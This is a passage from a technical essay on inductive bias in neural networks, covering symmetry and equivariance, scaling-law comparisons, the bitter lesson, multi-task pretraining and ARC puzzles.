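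Even when all the conditions hold, multiplying the effective number of examples may not reduce the error much. For a target with 26 input dimensions and one derivative, building in the eight symmetries of a square makes 1,000 examples count as 8,000, but the formula gives an error only about 14 percent lower. Bietti and colleagues point out that invariance does not remove the curse of dimensionality when the target is not smooth.

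Continuous symmetry groups can save more examples than finite ones because they lower the dimension of the task. Rotations in three-dimensional space have three degrees of freedom, so in the best case, a task with 30 coordinates and this symmetry is as hard as a task with 27.

### Measuring the exchange rate

In the June 2026 preprint *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, Adly tried to measure directly how the number of examples a symmetry saves depends on the size of its group. Experiments usually don't show this because they compare a network with and without a symmetry at only one training set size. In Adly's experiment, each input was a point in a ring divided into alternating "yes" and "no" sectors, with m of each. Rotating the ring by 1/m of a full circle leaves the labels unchanged, so the group of rotations has size m. Adly used seven values of m from 1 to 12 and flipped 5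 percent of the labels at random.

Each network had 1,185 weights. The symmetric network averaged its outputs over the m rotated copies of each input. A control network did the same with rotations of 0.7 times the correct angles, so it had the same structure and needed as much computation but imposed a symmetry that the task did not have. Two more networks had no built-in symmetry, and one of these had a penalty on large weights. Adly trained each network on sets of 50 to 6,400 examples, doubling the size each time, and recorded the smallest set at which at least three of five runs reached 80 percent accuracy.

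With 12 sectors, the symmetric network needed 400 examples and the plain network needed 6,400. This is a 16-fold saving, while in theory it should be 12-fold. To summarise the results across all group sizes, Adly fitted a line to the logarithm of the saving against the logarithm of m. A slope of 1 means that doubling the group size doubles the saving.

| Network | Slope compared with the plain network | 95% interval |
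|---|---|---|
| Correct rotations | 1.28 | 0.92 to 2.05 |
| Penalty on large weights | −0.04 | −0.66 to 1.09 |
| Wrong rotations | −0.77 | −1.93 to 1.48 |

The interval around the slope of 1.28 understates the uncertainty because it ignores differences between runs. When Adly took these into account, the interval widened to between −0.63 and 1.72, which includes zero. A repetition with smaller steps between training set sizes gave a slope of −0.82, with an interval too wide to support a conclusion. In another repetition, the symmetric network needed 1,600 examples for 12 sectors instead of 400. Adly also decided to compare slopes only after seeing the first results, and describes the study as exploratory. The experiment is compatible with the predicted saving but does not confirm it.

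The evidence that the correct symmetry does better than a wrong one is firmer. The slope for the correct rotations was 1.97 higher than the slope for the wrong ones, with an interval from 0.79 to 3.26, so the gain does not come merely from averaging or from constraining the network. Adly also reports that the wrong symmetry was worse than none, but this rests on the estimate of −0.77, whose interval includes zero.

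The same study tested data augmentation by training a network on all the rotated copies of each input. Tested on only the original input, the network never reached 80 percent with three or more sectors in the main experiment. When Adly averaged its outputs over the rotated copies at test time, it matched the symmetric network exactly, because the two were doing the same computation. Adly notes that this match would not hold for networks that also keep a symmetry in their intermediate layers.

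### What a bias costs when it does not fit

Building in a symmetry that the task lacks sets a minimum error, as the upside-down 6s and 9s showed. Suppose the pattern in the ten-patch task has the opposite meaning in one patch. A convolutional network that adds up its responses over all patches treats every patch alike, so it gets at least 10 percent of the images wrong however much data it has. It can come close to this level after a few dozen examples. A locally connected network has no such minimum because it learns each patch separately, but it still needs 250 to 350 examples. The slightly wrong bias is therefore the better choice only while data are scarce, as with a straight line fitted to a gently curved target.

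Even a correct symmetry can reduce what a network of a given size is able to represent. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Drawback of Enforcing Equivariance and its Compensation*, give an example with two inputs, a and b:

max(|a|, |b|, |a − b|) = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−b) + ReLU(b − a)

The function on the left does not change if a and b swap places or both change sign. An ordinary network can compute it with three hidden units, as the right-hand side shows. But if the designer builds the symmetry into every layer, each unit that responds to a needs a partner that responds to −a, and the network needs six units.

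Making the network larger makes up for the loss. Chen and colleagues proved, for networks with one hidden layer, that a network with the symmetry in every layer can represent any invariant function that an ordinary network can, using at most twice as many units. When an ordinary network can only approximate the target, a symmetric network with |G| times as many units is at least as accurate, provided that the data have the symmetry too. The larger network need not have more parameters to learn, because its weights are tied together. In the example, the symmetric network with six units has five free parameters, while the ordinary one with three units has nine. Building in the symmetry therefore mainly requires more computation, not more examples.

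A symmetry can also be correct for the labels but absent from the data. Photographs show baseballs in every orientation, whereas coffee mugs nearly always stand upright. An upside-down mug is still a mug, so invariance is correct, but the learner gains little from handling orientations that rarely occur. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues, 2025) tests for this by randomly rotating half of a dataset and training a small network to tell the rotated items from the untouched ones. If all orientations are equally common, the network cannot do better than 50 percent. If there are four possible orientations and every item has the same one, it can reach 87.5 percent, since a quarter of the random rotations leave the item unchanged.

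Lawrence and colleagues found strongly preferred orientations in several standard collections of molecules, materials and three-dimensional objects, including QM9 and ModelNet40. Imposing a symmetry on such data can remove useful information. For example, if the heavy objects in a dataset usually lie on their side, orientation helps tell them from light ones, even though weight does not depend on orientation. Augmentation with random rotations destroys this clue. For linear regression, Lawrence and colleagues proved that augmentation can hurt in this way when there are more features than examples, but always helps when there are clearly fewer features than examples.

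In experiments with real datasets, symmetric methods still helped on some that had preferred orientations but not on others. They helped least where the orientation was useful for predicting the label. A designer who knows that a symmetry holds for the labels also has to check whether it holds for the data before expecting it to reduce the number of examples needed.

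## Whether data and computing power can replace built-in structure

Building a correct symmetry into a network reduces the number of examples it needs, but this may be unnecessary when more examples are easy to get. Geman and colleagues thought that training sets would always be too small for hard tasks. They trained on 200 digits, whereas some image networks now train on billions of pictures. Many researchers now hold nearly the opposite view, that designers should build in as little as possible and rely on more data and computing power.

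### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) is the best-known statement of the view that computing power can replace built-in structure. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that make use of computation are the most effective in the long run, by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. During a single project the computing budget is roughly fixed, so adding human knowledge is the obvious way to improve a program. Over a slightly longer period, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake those that rely on human knowledge.

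Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. In each field, researchers built in what they knew, which helped at first. Progress then levelled off, and the breakthrough came from search or learning on a larger scale. He added that built-in knowledge tends to complicate a method in ways that make it harder to scale up. He argued that designers should leave out ideas such as space, objects and symmetries, and instead supply general methods for discovering such structure.

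This contradicts the strong claim but not the weak one, because search and learning methods also have built-in biases. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019), pointing out that convolutional networks, deep learning's most celebrated success in vision, depend on a human design for handling shifts in an object's position. Sutton had counted these networks as evidence for his view because they use little more than convolution and a few invariances, whereas older systems used hand-made detectors for edges and shapes. How much structure a general method may contain is a matter of judgement, so Sutton's lesson is easier to test as a claim about scale.

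A test needs two networks, one with some structure and one without, that learn the same task at many scales. In many experiments the error follows a scaling law:

L(C) = F · C^(−γ)

where C is the number of arithmetic operations spent on training. Built-in structure can change the level F, the exponent γ, or both.

Suppose the built-in structure divides F by r and leaves γ unchanged. The general network can then reach the same error with r^(1/γ) times as much computation, a fixed multiple that cheaper computers will eventually make affordable. If the structure raises γ, this multiple grows with the amount of computation used, and the general network falls further behind. If the structure lowers γ, the general network reaches a lower error once both have enough computation, as Sutton would predict.

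### Vision transformers and convolutional networks

Computer vision at first seemed to follow Sutton's pattern. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google cut pictures into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and fed them to an ordinary transformer as if they were words. Like any transformer, this vision transformer has to learn from the data which patches are neighbours.

After training on the 1.3 million images of ImageNet, the Vision Transformer was a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. With 14 million images, the two were about level. With 300 million images from an internal Google collection, the transformer did better. The largest transformer classified 88.6 percent of ImageNet's test images correctly, against 87.5 percent for the best comparable convolutional network, and its pretraining took about a quarter of the computing time.

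Later work made the result look less like a defeat for convolution. Hugo Touvron and colleagues at Facebook trained a vision transformer on ImageNet alone and reached 83.1 percent, mainly through heavy data augmentation. Altered copies of 1.3 million pictures could therefore provide part of what the transformer had needed from 300 million. In 2022 Zhuang Liu and colleagues modernised a standard convolutional network with design choices and training methods common for transformers. It reached 87.8 percent and matched the transformers of its day.

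In 2023, Samuel Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared convolutional networks with vision transformers at a much larger scale. They pretrained the convolutional networks on about four billion labelled pictures, using about as much computing power as others had used for the transformers. The convolutional networks matched the transformers' published results, and the best one reached 90.4 percent accuracy.

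With enough data, networks no longer needed convolution, but it did not limit their performance either. Whether to use it now depends largely on hardware and budget. The largest network in Meta's DINOv3 family (2025) is a vision transformer with seven billion parameters, trained on 1.7 billion unlabeled images. Meta then used it to train smaller networks, including convolutional ones for devices with little computing power.

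### Whether transformers learn to handle shifts

A vision transformer that matches a convolutional network's accuracy may have learned shift equivariance, or it may recognise pictures in some other way. Researchers who measured this have reached conflicting results.

Nate Gruver and colleagues reported in 2022 that networks become more equivariant as they get larger and more accurate, whatever their architecture. Some trained transformers were more equivariant than convolutional networks. They measured how fast a network's output changes as the image begins to move, after correcting for the change an equivariant network should show. Much of the departure from equivariance came from aliasing, which also affects convolutional networks.

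Renan Rojas-Gomez and colleagues found in 2023 that small shifts in an image can still change a vision transformer's output. They redesigned four transformers so that shifting the image could not change the predicted class. The redesigned versions were about as accurate as the originals.

These findings can both be true. Tiny movements of a picture may change the output little on average but still change the predicted class occasionally, when the picture lies close to the boundary between two classes. Cutting a picture into patches also makes some sensitivity likely, because moving the picture by 16 pixels changes only the positions of the patches, while moving it by one pixel changes the contents of every patch.

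Designers usually train vision transformers on randomly cropped pictures, so the same object appears in many positions. A transformer that handles shifts in position well may therefore have learned this from a bias that its designers put into the training examples.

### Equivariance and colliding objects

Physics allows a cleaner comparison, because the symmetry is exact and a simulator can produce as many examples as needed. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, simulated scenes in which 3 to 10 rigid objects move under gravity and collide. Triangles covered the surface of each object, with an average of about 5,500 per scene. Given the scene at two moments, a network had to predict the position of every triangle's corners at the next.

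One network was a standard transformer. The other, the Geometric Algebra Transformer, has a similar design, but its outputs turn, shift and reflect exactly as the scene does. Both networks had much structure built in. They ignored the order of the triangles, used half of their attention for triangles within the same object, and moved each object as a rigid whole. The experiment therefore tested the effect of adding one more piece of structure, the symmetry of space.

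In one series of experiments, Brehmer and colleagues fixed the training computation at 10¹⁸ operations and varied the amount of distinct training data by a factor of 100,000. With little data, the equivariant network was far better than the plain one. But the plain network caught up when they applied a new random transformation to each scene on every pass through the data and trained it for thousands of passes.

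In the other series, they gave both networks practically unlimited data and varied the budget from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations. The best achievable errors fitted these laws:

plain: L = 1.03 / C^0.268

equivariant: L = 0.14 / C^0.236

The equivariant network's error was about half that of the plain network at every compute budget. Data augmentation cannot remove this gap, because with unlimited data the plain network already trains on a new scene at every step. The 95 percent intervals for the two networks' scaling exponents overlap almost completely, so the symmetry appears to have lowered the error curve without changing its slope. The plain network needs about 13 times as many operations (2^(1/0.268)) to halve its error.

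In practice the advantage may be much smaller. Two models with the same theoretical operation count could differ by as much as ten times in training time, and the equivariant network used the hardware less efficiently. Brehmer and colleagues left open which network would do better when compared by training time. They also noted that their largest computing budget was about a millionth of what the largest language models of the time had used.

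### Four networks for molecules

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found a much larger effect. Their networks predicted the energy of a molecule and the force on each of its atoms. Chemists want such networks because accurate quantum-mechanical calculations of these quantities are slow. The networks were each trained in a single pass over 34 million molecules.

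All four networks pass messages between atoms, but they represent geometry differently:

- MPNN receives the direction and distance from each atom to the others it exchanges messages with, and has no built-in rotational symmetry.
- EGNN keeps a set of arrows for each atom, which turn with the molecule.
- GemNet-OC uses distances and angles, including angles that depend on four atoms at once.
- eSEN keeps more detailed geometric quantities, which also turn with the molecule in a prescribed way.

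For each network, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh fitted one exponent for how fast the error falls with more data and another for how fast it falls with more computation. The last two columns follow from the exponent for computation.

| Network | Exponent for data | Exponent for computation | Error left after 1,000 times more computation | Computation needed for a tenfold cut in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
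| MPNN | 0.31 | 0.14 | 37% | 11 million times |
| EGNN | 0.39 | 0.17 | 30% | 600,000 times |
| GemNet-OC | 0.50 | 0.26 | 17% | 8,000 times |
| eSEN | 0.75 | 0.40 | 6% | 300 times |

If MPNN and eSEN started with the same error, eSEN's error would be one-sixth of MPNN's after a thousandfold increase in computation. The network with more built-in structure gains more from scale, which is the opposite of what the bitter lesson predicts. The networks ranked in the same order when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured computation in hours on a graphics processor (GPU), which includes the extra time that the equivariant networks' slower operations take.

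They also tried to teach MPNN the symmetry. In one experiment, they added a penalty for errors on five rotated copies of each molecule. This made slightly better use of the data but took six times as many operations per molecule, and the exponent for computation did not change. In another, they trained on 1 percent of the molecules for 100 passes. Without augmentation, MPNN overfitted and departed from its scaling law. Randomly rotating the molecules restored the law with the same exponent of 0.14, while eSEN kept its steeper scaling. Augmentation thus made up for the shortage of molecules but did not improve MPNN's scaling.

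The exponents of EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN probably differ because the networks vary in how much geometric detail they can represent. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh describe the exponents as rising with the degree of equivariance, but all three networks respect rotation, so that symmetry can't explain the differences among them. Allowing eSEN to use finer geometric quantities raised its exponent further. The smallest increase in the table is from MPNN to EGNN, the simplest of the three equivariant networks.

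Theorems on how much data built-in symmetry saves do not predict such large differences either. In Stone's formula, removing the three rotational degrees of freedom from a task with 30 coordinates raises the exponent by at most 11 percent, whereas the exponent for data more than doubles from MPNN to eSEN. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh point out that symmetry seems to do more here than reduce the number of dimensions, and that no theory yet explains this additional effect.

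### A transformer with no chemistry built in

In *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors* (2025, since revised), Kreiman, Bai and colleagues took the general approach much further. They gave a transformer designed for language the type and raw coordinates of each atom, along with the molecule's total charge and spin. They removed the position codes, so the order of the atoms did not matter in the final network, but did not specify which atoms interact or how forces depend on distance. They trained the network on four million molecules from Open Molecules 2025, the collection that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also used.

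Kreiman and colleagues then measured how strongly the atoms attended to each other. In the early layers, attention fell off with the distance r between two atoms roughly as 1/r², as electrostatic force does. In later layers it fell off roughly as 1/r, as electrostatic energy does. Early attention faded at 6 to 12 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), which is about where designers of specialised networks usually stop counting atoms as neighbours. In later layers, isolated atoms attended over longer distances than tightly packed ones, which a fixed cutoff does not allow.

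Attention is not a force, so its resemblance to one could be a coincidence. To check this, Kreiman and colleagues trained a transformer on each of three artificial energies, which fell off as 1/r, 1/r² and 1/r⁴. The exponents in the attention patterns closely tracked the true ones. Small models trained on little data got the values themselves wrong, but accuracy improved as data and model size grew.

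Kreiman and colleagues compared the largest transformer, which had a billion parameters, with a six-million-parameter eSEN network trained on the same data with a similar number of operations. They tested both on molecules whose compositions were not in the training set.

| | Transformer | eSEN |
|---|---|---|
| Training operations | 8.5 × 10¹⁹ | about 10²⁰ |
| Average energy error (meV) | 118.0 | 129.8 |
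| Average force error (meV per ångström) | 18.4 | 13.0 |
| Time per prediction, 100 atoms (milliseconds) | 17.2 | 26.3 |

The transformer's energy error was 9 percent lower than eSEN's, but its force error was 41 percent higher. Forces matter most for simulating how molecules move. Even so, in simulations of ten molecules, the transformer's distances between atoms were closer than eSEN's to those from a larger reference network. The transformer also ran faster despite its size, because current chips and software suit transformers well. This supports Sutton's remark that specialised methods are harder to scale up.

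The title overstates what the experiment shows. Kreiman and colleagues knew about rotational symmetry in advance and supplied it by rotating the training molecules at random. After training, when they turned a molecule, the predicted forces turned with it almost exactly, with an average cosine similarity above 0.99. By contrast, they had not told the network anything about how forces weaken with distance.

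### Why the scaling studies disagree

On the face of it, equivariance gave a fixed advantage in one study, a growing advantage in another, and no clear advantage in the third. Part of the explanation is that an exponent for computation combines two others. Both Brehmer and colleagues and Ngo and Ravanbakhsh modelled the error as

L = A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the amount of training data. Computation is proportional to N × D. The best way to spend a fixed budget keeps the two terms in proportion, so N^α grows in step with D^β. Solving for the error gives an exponent for computation of

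γ = αβ / (α + β)

| Study | Network | α (parameters) | β (data) | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brehmer and colleagues | Plain transformer | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Brehmer and colleagues | Equivariant transformer | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| Ngo and Ravanbakhsh | MPNN | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Ngo and Ravanbakhsh | eSEN | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.39 |

(For molecules, these values of γ differ slightly from the earlier ones because they come from the formula and not from a direct fit.)

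In both studies, the equivariant network has a much higher β, so it gains more from added data, but the results for parameters differ. With colliding objects, the equivariant network gained less from added parameters than the plain one, which cancelled its advantage with data. Brehmer and colleagues suggest that the equivariant network's geometric operations can easily express free flight and gravity, while detecting collisions takes a lot of ordinary computation in either network. If so, the built-in structure suited the motion between collisions, which was the easy part of the task.

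Ngo and Ravanbakhsh had wanted to include plain transformers but found them unstable at larger sizes, so they used MPNN as the network without symmetry. MPNN got worse when they added layers, a known weakness of simple message passing, whereas the equivariant networks kept improving up to 12 or more layers. MPNN's low exponents may therefore partly reflect its own weaknesses as a general network rather than its lack of symmetry. A plain transformer had an exponent of 0.27 on the collision task, about the same as GemNet-OC's on molecules, although exponents from different tasks are not strictly comparable.

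The studies also differ in scale. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, who call their settings academic-scale, stopped enlarging their networks once the networks filled the 40 gigabytes of memory on a single graphics processor. Kreiman and colleagues trained a transformer with a billion parameters and found that it was still improving with size. But they compared it with eSEN at only one computing budget, so their results don't show which would be ahead with ten times the computation. Training a stable plain transformer and eSEN on the same molecules over a wide range of budgets could settle the question.

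Lippmann and Hamprecht reviewed this debate in September 2026 and found the evidence conflicting. Built-in structure is usually expected to help most when data are scarce. In some recent studies, including their own, networks with built-in symmetry (equivariance) instead improved faster as data grew, while networks with data augmentation were more accurate on small datasets. Lippmann and Hamprecht advise against any general rule for or against equivariance, because it is rarely clear in advance how much an exact symmetry will matter for a given problem.

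### AlphaFold drops a symmetry

AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a prominent case of designers removing a symmetry they had built in. AlphaFold 2 (2021) positioned the parts of a protein with a specialised form of attention whose results did not depend on which way the protein faced. AlphaFold 3 (2024), which also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, replaced this component with a more ordinary network that works directly on atom coordinates, starting from random positions and removing the noise step by step. Its designers trained it to handle different orientations and positions by randomly rotating and shifting the training structures.

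AlphaFold 3's developers, as quoted by Lippmann and Hamprecht, explained that the architecture turned out not to need the symmetry, so they left it out "to simplify the machine learning architecture". AlphaFold 3 was more accurate than its predecessor on many kinds of problem, but so much else had changed that it is hard to tell from the comparison how much the symmetry mattered.

Simpler architectures have practical value. Equivariant networks are slower and harder to train, and Lippmann and Hamprecht note that the recipes for training them are less standardised. For companies with large computing budgets, staff time for development and debugging may be scarcer than computing power.

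AlphaFold 3 is still far from a general-purpose learner. It keeps a table with an entry for every pair of building blocks in the molecule and updates these entries in groups of three, using an operation based on the geometry of triangles. It also uses the sequences of related proteins, which contain evolutionary evidence of which parts touch. The designers removed a built-in exact symmetry that the model could easily learn from randomly rotated examples, but kept knowledge about proteins that would be much harder to supply through extra training examples.

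### Orientations missing from the training data

Augmentation can replace a built-in symmetry only if it covers all the transformations that matter. Hongbo Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, tested augmentation that covered only some of them, using networks that predicted how simulated objects would move after an action.

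When data augmentation covered all orientations, a plain network's error on orientations outside its original training range was only 1.06 times its error inside that range in two dimensions, and 1.46 times in three. With enough data, the plain network's error over all orientations fell below that of an equivariant network.

Wang then limited the random rotations to half a circle in two dimensions and to at most 90 degrees in three, a range that includes only about 18 percent of all three-dimensional rotations. To see whether scale could make up for the missing orientations, Wang enlarged the plain network to up to 313 times the size of the equivariant one and increased the training scenes from 256 to 4,096.

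Increasing the scale did not make the plain network as accurate on orientations missing from its training data as on those the data covered. In two dimensions, its error on the missing orientations was 30 times its error on the covered ones at the smallest scale and 49 times at the largest. In three dimensions, the ratio was between 41 and 106. The equivariant network's ratio was exactly 1, as it must be, because its internal representation and the correct answer both rotate with the input. The difference between them therefore rotates too, which leaves its length unchanged.

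Wang explains that the figure rose from 30 to 49 because more data reduced the plain network's error faster on the covered orientations than on the missing ones. An error that is equal in every orientation can still be large. In another experiment, with 512 training examples from a narrow range of orientations, the equivariant network's relative error was 0.43 everywhere. A plain network with seven times as many parameters scored 0.22 within that range and 3.15 outside it, where predicting no change would score 1.

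Wang worked alone on a laptop, with networks thousands of times smaller than those in the scaling studies. Most of the simulated worlds were also built from the same kind of operations as the equivariant network, which gave that network an advantage. When Wang added a force along a fixed direction, which breaks the symmetry, the equivariant network could not learn that part of the motion. The comparison supports a narrower point that does not depend on network size. More examples of the same orientations contain no information about other orientations unless the learner already has some bias that connects them, so scale helps only if it adds new orientations to the data or if the network's own biases happen to make the connection.

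### When feedback is slow

Sutton's argument depends on computation becoming cheaper, and cheaper computation is most useful where it can also produce training examples. AlphaZero generated its own games, because a computer can apply the rules of chess. A simulator produced the collisions for Brehmer and colleagues, and quantum-mechanical calculations produced the energies and forces for the molecules. In all these cases, more computation can produce more data. Protein structures, by contrast, come mostly from laboratory experiments that can take months, and a robot can gather experience only as fast as it moves.

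Slow feedback affects the designer as well as the network. If a test takes minutes, a designer can try many architectures and keep the one that works, as architecture searches do by comparing candidates on held-out examples. If it takes months, the first few attempts have to be good, which depends mainly on knowledge of the task. Lippmann and Hamprecht likewise say that known symmetries may be decisive when data are expensive to collect.

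Even when examples are slow to collect, a symmetry does not have to be built into the architecture. Rotating a recorded example takes very little computation, so augmentation can supply the missing orientations. But the designer has to know the correct answer for each altered copy. Changing a protein's sequence does not produce a new training example, because the correct structure of the changed sequence is what the program is supposed to predict.

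Wang's test with a real robot arm shows what can happen when the designer neither builds in rotational symmetry nor augments the data. The data were 1,240 movements from 40 recorded sessions, in which the arm nearly always pointed down. A plain network and an equivariant one predicted new movements in the usual orientation about equally well. When Wang rotated the test movements into arbitrary orientations, the plain network's error rose elevenfold, while the equivariant network's error did not change. The plain network had 4.5 times as many parameters and was trained without augmentation.

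## Biases learned from other tasks

A learner that lacks the right built-in bias can also acquire one from other tasks, an option that Geman and colleagues did not consider. Jonathan Baxter worked it out in the mid-1990s. In *Learning Internal Representations*, Baxter accepted their 1992 diagnosis and asked where researchers get their prior knowledge, since they often solve problems even though most training sets contain too little information to determine a solution. Sometimes the knowledge comes from physics. In character recognition, the data come from people's brains, which nobody understands well enough to model, so researchers rely on what they know of similar problems. Baxter proposed having the learning algorithm learn from those similar problems directly.

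### Baxter's theorem

Baxter divided the learner into two parts. The first, the representation, turns the raw input into features and serves every task. The second is a small output function, and each task has its own. In character recognition, for example, one task is to say whether a picture shows a 1, another whether it shows a 2, and so on for the characters of every alphabet.

A single task cannot determine a good representation. Baxter gives the extreme example of a representation that records only whether a picture shows a 1. A learner using it can recognise 1s after one or two examples, but the representation discards the information needed to recognise any other character.

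The 1995 conference paper, also called *Learning Internal Representations*, proves that a learner training on n tasks with a shared representation needs a number of examples per task of the order of

a + b/n

while a learner that takes each task separately needs a + b. If both parts are neural networks, a is roughly proportional to the number of weights in one output network, and b to the number in the shared one. Counting unknowns gives the same formula. The n tasks together have n·a + b weights to determine. If each task supplies m examples and each example settles about one weight, then n·m = n·a + b, and dividing by n gives m = a + b/n.

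Suppose a is 10 and b is 10,000, the number of weights in a single unit that reads an image of 100 × 100 pixels. Ignoring constants, one task on its own needs 10,010 examples. If 1,000 tasks share the representation, each needs only 20, so together they need 20,000 examples, compared with about ten million if the learner treats them separately.

A new task outside the thousand is a harder case. Baxter proved that the representation will probably suit new tasks if the learner has trained on the order of b tasks. In the example, this means about 10,000 tasks with 11 examples each, after which a new task needs only about 10 examples. This is a worst-case bound, and Baxter expected that far fewer tasks would be enough in practice.

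The guarantee holds only if all the tasks, including the new ones, come from the same "environment", a fixed probability distribution over tasks. This is the usual assumption that training and test examples come from the same source, applied to tasks instead of examples. A representation learned from handwritten characters may also help with faces, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Baxter tested the idea on a ring of ten pixels. Each picture had one unbroken run of one to four lit pixels anywhere on the ring, so there were 40 pictures. The tasks were the 14 yes/no functions that depend only on the length of the run, leaving out the two that always give the same answer. The more functions the network learned together, the fewer examples it needed for each. Its shared part also learned to give nearly the same output for a run wherever it lay on the ring. LeCun had built a similar insensitivity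 to position into the digit networks by sharing weights, while Baxter's network learned it from the tasks, although Baxter had chosen only tasks with that symmetry.

### Pretraining and prompts

Pretraining applies the same idea on a much larger scale. Some image networks train on millions or billions of pictures before they learn a particular task. Language models learn to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, so the same weights have to handle tasks as different as continuing a recipe, finishing a translation and supplying the next line of a proof. A company can then adapt a language model to its own task with a modest number of examples, because pretraining has already met most of the data requirement that Baxter called b.

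In in-context learning, the user puts a few examples of a task into the prompt, and the model continues the pattern without any change in its weights. Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI drew wide attention to this in 2020 with GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion weights. GPT-3 got about 77 percent of two-digit additions right when given only the question, and all of them right when the prompt also contained some 50 worked sums. Fifty sums would not teach an untrained network to add, but GPT-3 had already more or less learned to, and the examples showed which of its many skills to use.

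Pretraining can give a model an inductive bias. Suppose a prompt contains the example 2 → 4 and asks for the output that goes with 3. Doubling gives 6 and adding two gives 5, and both rules fit the example. If doubling was three times as common as adding two in similar passages of the training text, the best prediction is 6 with probability ¾ and 5 with probability ¼. A second example, 5 → 10, rules out adding two. The preference between rules that fit equally well is a learned prior because it comes from how often each rule occurred in other texts.

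Baxter's condition still applies. Web text covers most of what people write about, so it is a very broad environment, but the theorem gives no guarantee for a task unlike any in it.

### Many small grammars

For years, composition was a standard example of something neural networks could not learn without special structure. A person who learns a new verb, "to dax", immediately understands "dax twice". In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained recurrent networks to turn simple commands into sequences of actions. The networks saw "jump" only on its own during training, but saw other verbs in many combinations, such as "walk twice". When they were tested on combinations with "jump", even the best network got only about 1 percent right.

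In 2023 the same two researchers got a standard transformer to do this by changing its training but not its architecture. They first gave 25 people a small invented language in which words stood for coloured circles. For example, if "dax" means a red circle, "dax fep" means three red circles and "zup" means a yellow circle, then "zup fep" should mean three yellow circles. The participants studied 14 examples and then interpreted ten new phrases, giving the answer that follows from the grammar about 81 percent of the time.

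Lake and Baroni then trained a transformer with about 1.4 million weights on 100,000 episodes, each with a different randomly generated grammar. In each episode, the network received a handful of examples and had to interpret new phrases. Word meanings changed between episodes, so the network could not rely on memorising them and had to learn to work out a grammar from examples. On the invented language it was right about 82 percent of the time. It also made the kinds of mistakes people make, because Lake and Baroni had included them in its training examples.

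They also applied the method to the older commands by swapping the meanings of words between episodes. The error rate on new combinations fell below 1 percent. But the network still failed completely when the correct output was longer than any in training, as transformers had on long strings. Training had taught it to recombine words, but no episode had required it to go beyond a familiar length.

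Philipp Mondorf and colleagues applied the method to pictures in 2025. They trained a small transformer on grids in which objects moved, turned or changed in other ways, and it learned to handle new combinations of these changes. It clearly outperformed the general-purpose models o3-mini, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

In both studies, the designers wanted models to learn composition and wrote programs to generate examples of it, much as in data augmentation. The models' ability to compose is therefore weaker evidence against the strong claim than the same ability would be in a model trained on ordinary text.

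### A doubt from 2016

Brenden Lake had earlier doubted that training on many tasks would be enough. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), which he wrote with Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman, compared people with DeepMind's Atari program on the game Frostbite, in which the player hops between ice floes to build an igloo. After about 924 hours of play, the program scored less than a tenth as much as the human player did after about two.

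Lake and colleagues listed what they thought machines lacked, including an intuitive grasp of physics and of other people's goals, causal models, and representations made of reusable parts. They also considered learning from other tasks important, but the networks of the time gained much less from it than people do. They suggested that machines might first need compositional and causal representations to get the full benefit. On that view, general training can refine the right kind of representation but may not produce it.

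A good test of this doubt, suggested by Frostbite, is to give a machine a new game with no instructions and measure how much play it needs to learn it.

### The ARC puzzles

François Chollet, then at Google, designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019 with this kind of comparison in mind. Chollet argued that a high score at a particular skill is little evidence of intelligence, because the skill can come from built-in knowledge or practice. He thought a fair test should make its assumptions about prior knowledge explicit and measure how efficiently the test-taker learns something new. Each ARC puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, and an unknown rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to infer the rule and produce the exact output for another grid. The puzzles assume only a few priors, such as objects that hold together and persist, counting,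 simple geometry, and goals.

The original set, now called ARC-AGI-1, has two successors. ARC-AGI-2 (2025) uses the same format with harder rules, and ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) consists of small games without instructions.

One line of work uses very small networks that get a lot of help from their designers. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has about 7 million weights and repeatedly applies the same two-layer network to its own output. Its designers also create up to 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle by swapping colours and by rotating, reflecting or shifting the grids. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) simplified the recursion and raised the scores somewhat.

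Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, studied what contributed to a trained TRM's score. With one attempt at each original puzzle, the model solved 29.25 percent of 400 puzzles. When it solved 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle and voted on the answer, it reached 40 percent. The designers' knowledge that a puzzle stays valid when its colours or orientation change therefore helped the model solve 43 more puzzles. Recursion contributed little when the network was answering. With voting, the score was 38.25 percent after one step, and further steps added about two points, though recursion may have helped more during training.

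The network also learned a separate list of numbers for each puzzle from that puzzle's solved examples. When Roye-Azar and colleagues replaced these lists with blank or random ones, the score dropped to zero. They suggest the list acts like a stored program for the puzzle, and the small network like an interpreter that runs it. This resembles Baxter's division into a shared part and a part for each task.

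A plain transformer of similar size does about as well. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained one from scratch in an hour and a half on a single graphics card, and it too used a separate list of numbers for each puzzle.

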